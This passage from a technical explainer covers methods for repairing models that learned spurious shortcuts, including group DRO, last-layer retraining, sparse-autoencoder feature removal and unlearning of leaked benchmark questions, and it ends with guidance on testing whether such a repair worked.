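A weight penalty is a standard cure for overfitting, but when Sagawa and colleagues used it alone, it made the network rely much more on the shortcut. Without the penalty, the network fitted every training image, including the 56 exceptions, which it probably memorised. The penalty prevented it from fitting every image, and errors on the few that contradicted the background added least to the loss. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% even in training. Early stopping had the same effect, with a worst-group test accuracy of 6.7%. Group DRO, however, needs a strong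 penalty, because once the network fits every group perfectly, no group has a high loss for the method to give more weight to. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, group DRO without a strong penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training.

The allowance in the last row adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, because small groups tend to have larger generalisation gaps. With C = 2, the best value on the validation images, it adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for a group of 3,498.

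Giving every group the same total weight is easier than group DRO and worked nearly as well on the two image datasets. But on a language task with six groups, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Both methods require someone to know the cue in advance and record it for every training example, which for CelebA means 162,770 photographs.

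### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on the same images with plain grey backgrounds, so the network could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

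They therefore froze every layer except the last and fitted a new last layer, which is a logistic regression, on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. The two-weight model for cows and camels shows why this can work. Ordinary training gives its shape and ground signals weights of a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, and refitting changes only these weights, not the signals. If each animal appears equally often on grass and sand in the new data, the ground no longer helps to predict the label, and refitting gives a = 1 and b = 0.

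| Dataset | Average before | Average after | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 94.2% | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 95.3% | 91.3% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 82.8% | 82.1% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 92.1% | 87.2% | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Among 10,000 new photographs with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, about 117 would show a waterbird on land. If that is the worst group both before and after the repair, errors in it fall from 29 to 8, while errors on all the other photographs rise from about 161 to 572. The repaired network makes fewer errors overall only if waterbirds on land make up more than about 19% of the photographs (assuming the other groups keep their relative sizes). Most of the lost accuracy probably came from using the background, which helps when it matches the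 bird 95% of the time. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on where people will use the network and how serious each kind of error is.

This repair takes minutes on one graphics processor and needs the cue recorded only for a smaller set of images. It cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images that paired an easy cue (a handwritten 0 or 1) with a hard task (telling cars from trucks). When the digit and the vehicle always agreed in training, the researchers could no longer reliably tell cars from trucks using the network's activations.

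Earlier work had reported gains from last-layer retraining even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, suspected that retraining itself favoured a better classifier, but their experiments did not support this. When they controlled the balance of both sets, retraining generally helped only if the held-out set was better balanced. Most of the benefit comes from the extra information about groups, so a team without it should expect little from this method. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, included medical data and also found that a retrained network can remain susceptible to the shortcut.

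Group labels matter even for methods that don't train on them. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains another with extra weight on the first model's mistakes. *SAGE* (2026) reports that Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 81.1% when users choose its settings with group-labelled validation data, and 40.6% when they have no group labels. In the same comparison, DISC, a newer method that uses no group labels, trails last-layer retraining on Waterbirds (88.7% against 92.9%) but matches it on another image dataset, MetaShift (73.5% against 72.8%, within the variation between runs).

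In many real cases, far fewer examples contradict the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mostly gave each method 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each of the rarest groups had only eight training images and two validation images, so a balanced subset of the training set has 32 images. Methods based on explanations generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates slightly altered images that change the network's decision and adds them to the training data, was the most consistent. It was also the only method tested that needed no group labels. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it during the main training, so the comparison may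 understate how well group DRO can work.

### Removing internal features

All the repairs that weight or balance groups fail if the training data contain no exceptions to the misleading pattern. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) created this situation with short biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, could get every label right from gender alone. On a balanced test set, it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

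Their repair, called SHIFT, relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few features from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢvᵢ

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i for the current input, and most of the fᵢ are zero. Marks and colleagues estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each feature to zero, and selected the 67 with large effects. They read passages that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession (such as features that promote feminine words), and set those to zero.

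| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data, for comparison | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, although the repair used no labels that separated gender from profession. SHIFT is the nearest equivalent to deleting a column from a table, and both depend on a person recognising what doesn't belong. That was fairly easy here, because gender is not part of the definition of a nurse. It would be harder to judge a feature that represents some texture in a tissue sample. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and inspecting the features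 would miss any cue in that remainder.

Marks and colleagues could not do the same with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%. If the 2026 findings about interpretable neurons hold up, this repair might not require an autoencoder in larger models, but someone would have to test it.

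*SAEBench* (2025) turned the method into an automatic score for autoencoders:

score = (accuracy after removal - accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training - accuracy before)

The profession accuracies in the table give (88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9), or 0.86. The worst-group accuracies give 0.76, so the average overstates how complete the repair was. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this benchmark to show that a new way of training autoencoders isolates unwanted cues better in Pythia-160M. However, the automatic version uses labels for the cue to choose which features to remove. It measures how cleanly a known cue can be removed, but does not test the most useful part of SHIFT, a person's ability to find a cue nobody had named.

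### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training set. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, deleting the records is enough. For linear regression, the leave-one-out formula gives the exact result. For a large network, the exact method is to retrain without the examples, but this usually takes too much computation, so researchers adjust the existing weights to try to approximate the retrained model.

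It is hard to tell from a total score how closely a repaired model matches one that never saw the leaked questions. In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) deliberately trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on half of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They trained a control model on the other half to show how well the first model would have done on the leaked questions without seeing them.

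Their method trains five copies of the contaminated model on the same data in different orders. The copies tend to agree on questions that are easy anyway and vary more on memorised ones. If σ is the standard deviation of the probability they give to the right answer, the method multiplies that probability by 1 - 2σ. A probability of 0.9 with σ = 0.3 becomes 0.36. This corrected output can replace the model's own answer or, in the unlearning version, serve as a target for further training. The last column of the table gives the average distance between the model's probability for the right answer and the control's.

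| Model | Accuracy, leaked questions | Accuracy, other questions | Distance from control, leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 60.6% | 42.2% | 0.231 |
| Questions reworded and answers reordered | 51.8% | 41.5% | 0.230 |
| Corrected outputs | 43.7% | 30.0% | 0.148 |
| Unlearning | 52.1% | 33.3% | 0.166 |
| Control | 43.4% | | 0 |

Correcting the outputs brought the score on leaked questions to within 0.3 points of the control, but that score alone is not enough to judge the repair. Accuracy on questions that had never leaked fell by 12.2 points, and the probabilities for leaked questions moved only about a third of the way to the control's. Rewording the questions removed half of the inflated score without bringing the probabilities any closer to the control's. Unlearning brought them closer than rewording did, but, like correcting the outputs, it reduced the model's performance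 on other questions.

Text can also remain in a model after it seems to be gone. For example, commercial models reproduced some passages only after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels. A test of unlearning should therefore include further training on related material that does not contain the removed text. The tester should give the same training to a control model that never saw the text, because some of the recovered text may be predictable. If the repaired model reproduces much more of the text than the control does, the text was still in its weights.

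### Testing the repair

A team should set the pass mark before the repair, when nobody has a result to defend. The pass mark needs a minimum score on the fault being repaired and a limit on how much performance can fall elsewhere. If a team requires at least 90% accuracy in every group and allows average accuracy to fall by at most five points, the last-layer repair passes on Waterbirds, where the worst group reached 92.9% and average accuracy fell by 3.9 points. It fails on CelebA, where the worst group reached 88.3%. *AbsTopK* (2025) applies a similar rule to unlearning, counting only settings that keep a score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, above 0.99. It then reports the best result among those settings. Because the best result is partly luck, someone should repeat the measurement on new questions.

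The test data must be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to train, choose or adjust the repair. They must also include enough examples from the rarest group. With 56 images, an accuracy of 92.9% has a standard error of 3.4 points, so it can't be distinguished from 90%. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.8 points. Delzer and Bender found that small validation sets were unreliable even for choosing between versions of a repair. If a group has only two images, a model that is right 75% of the time has a 56% chance of getting both right and scoring 100%.

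The tester then repeats the test that exposed the original fault, using the same inputs on the old model and the repaired one. If the classifier labeled a car as a horse when a caption tag was pasted onto it, the tester pastes the tag again. For memorized text, the tester repeats the old prompts and adds longer ones, since the repaired model may still reproduce the text when given prompts that weren't used in the repair.

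A model can pass that test by switching to another cue. Suppose that the cows on grass and the cows on sand all stand behind fences, and that no camel does. Let f be +1 for a fence and -1 for none, with a signal as strong as the ground's:

prediction = a·s + b·(3g) + c·(3f)

Retraining from zero on data balanced for the ground gives a = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 0.3. Changing the ground no longer affects the output, so the repair passes the original test. But for a cow without a fence the output is 0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8, and the model still classifies it as a camel. The same problem occurs in a traditional model when an analyst deletes the asthma column and wheezing takes over part of its effect, but there the analyst can see the new coefficient directly.

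The tester can look for substitute cues in a network by clustering its heatmaps again, testing it at a site not used in the repair, and breaking down its errors by variables that the repair did not balance. Repeating the repair with several random seeds also helps, because the resulting networks may rely on different cues. Balancing every suspected cue at once soon becomes impractical. With two classes and k yes-or-no cues there are 2ᵏ⁺¹ groups, so three cues make 16. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists this among the main weaknesses of group-based repairs, since each group then has too few examples to represent its members well.

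If the repair fails, the next attempt needs new test data, or at least a stricter pass mark that allows for the extra try. This is easier to forget with a traditional model because another attempt takes seconds.
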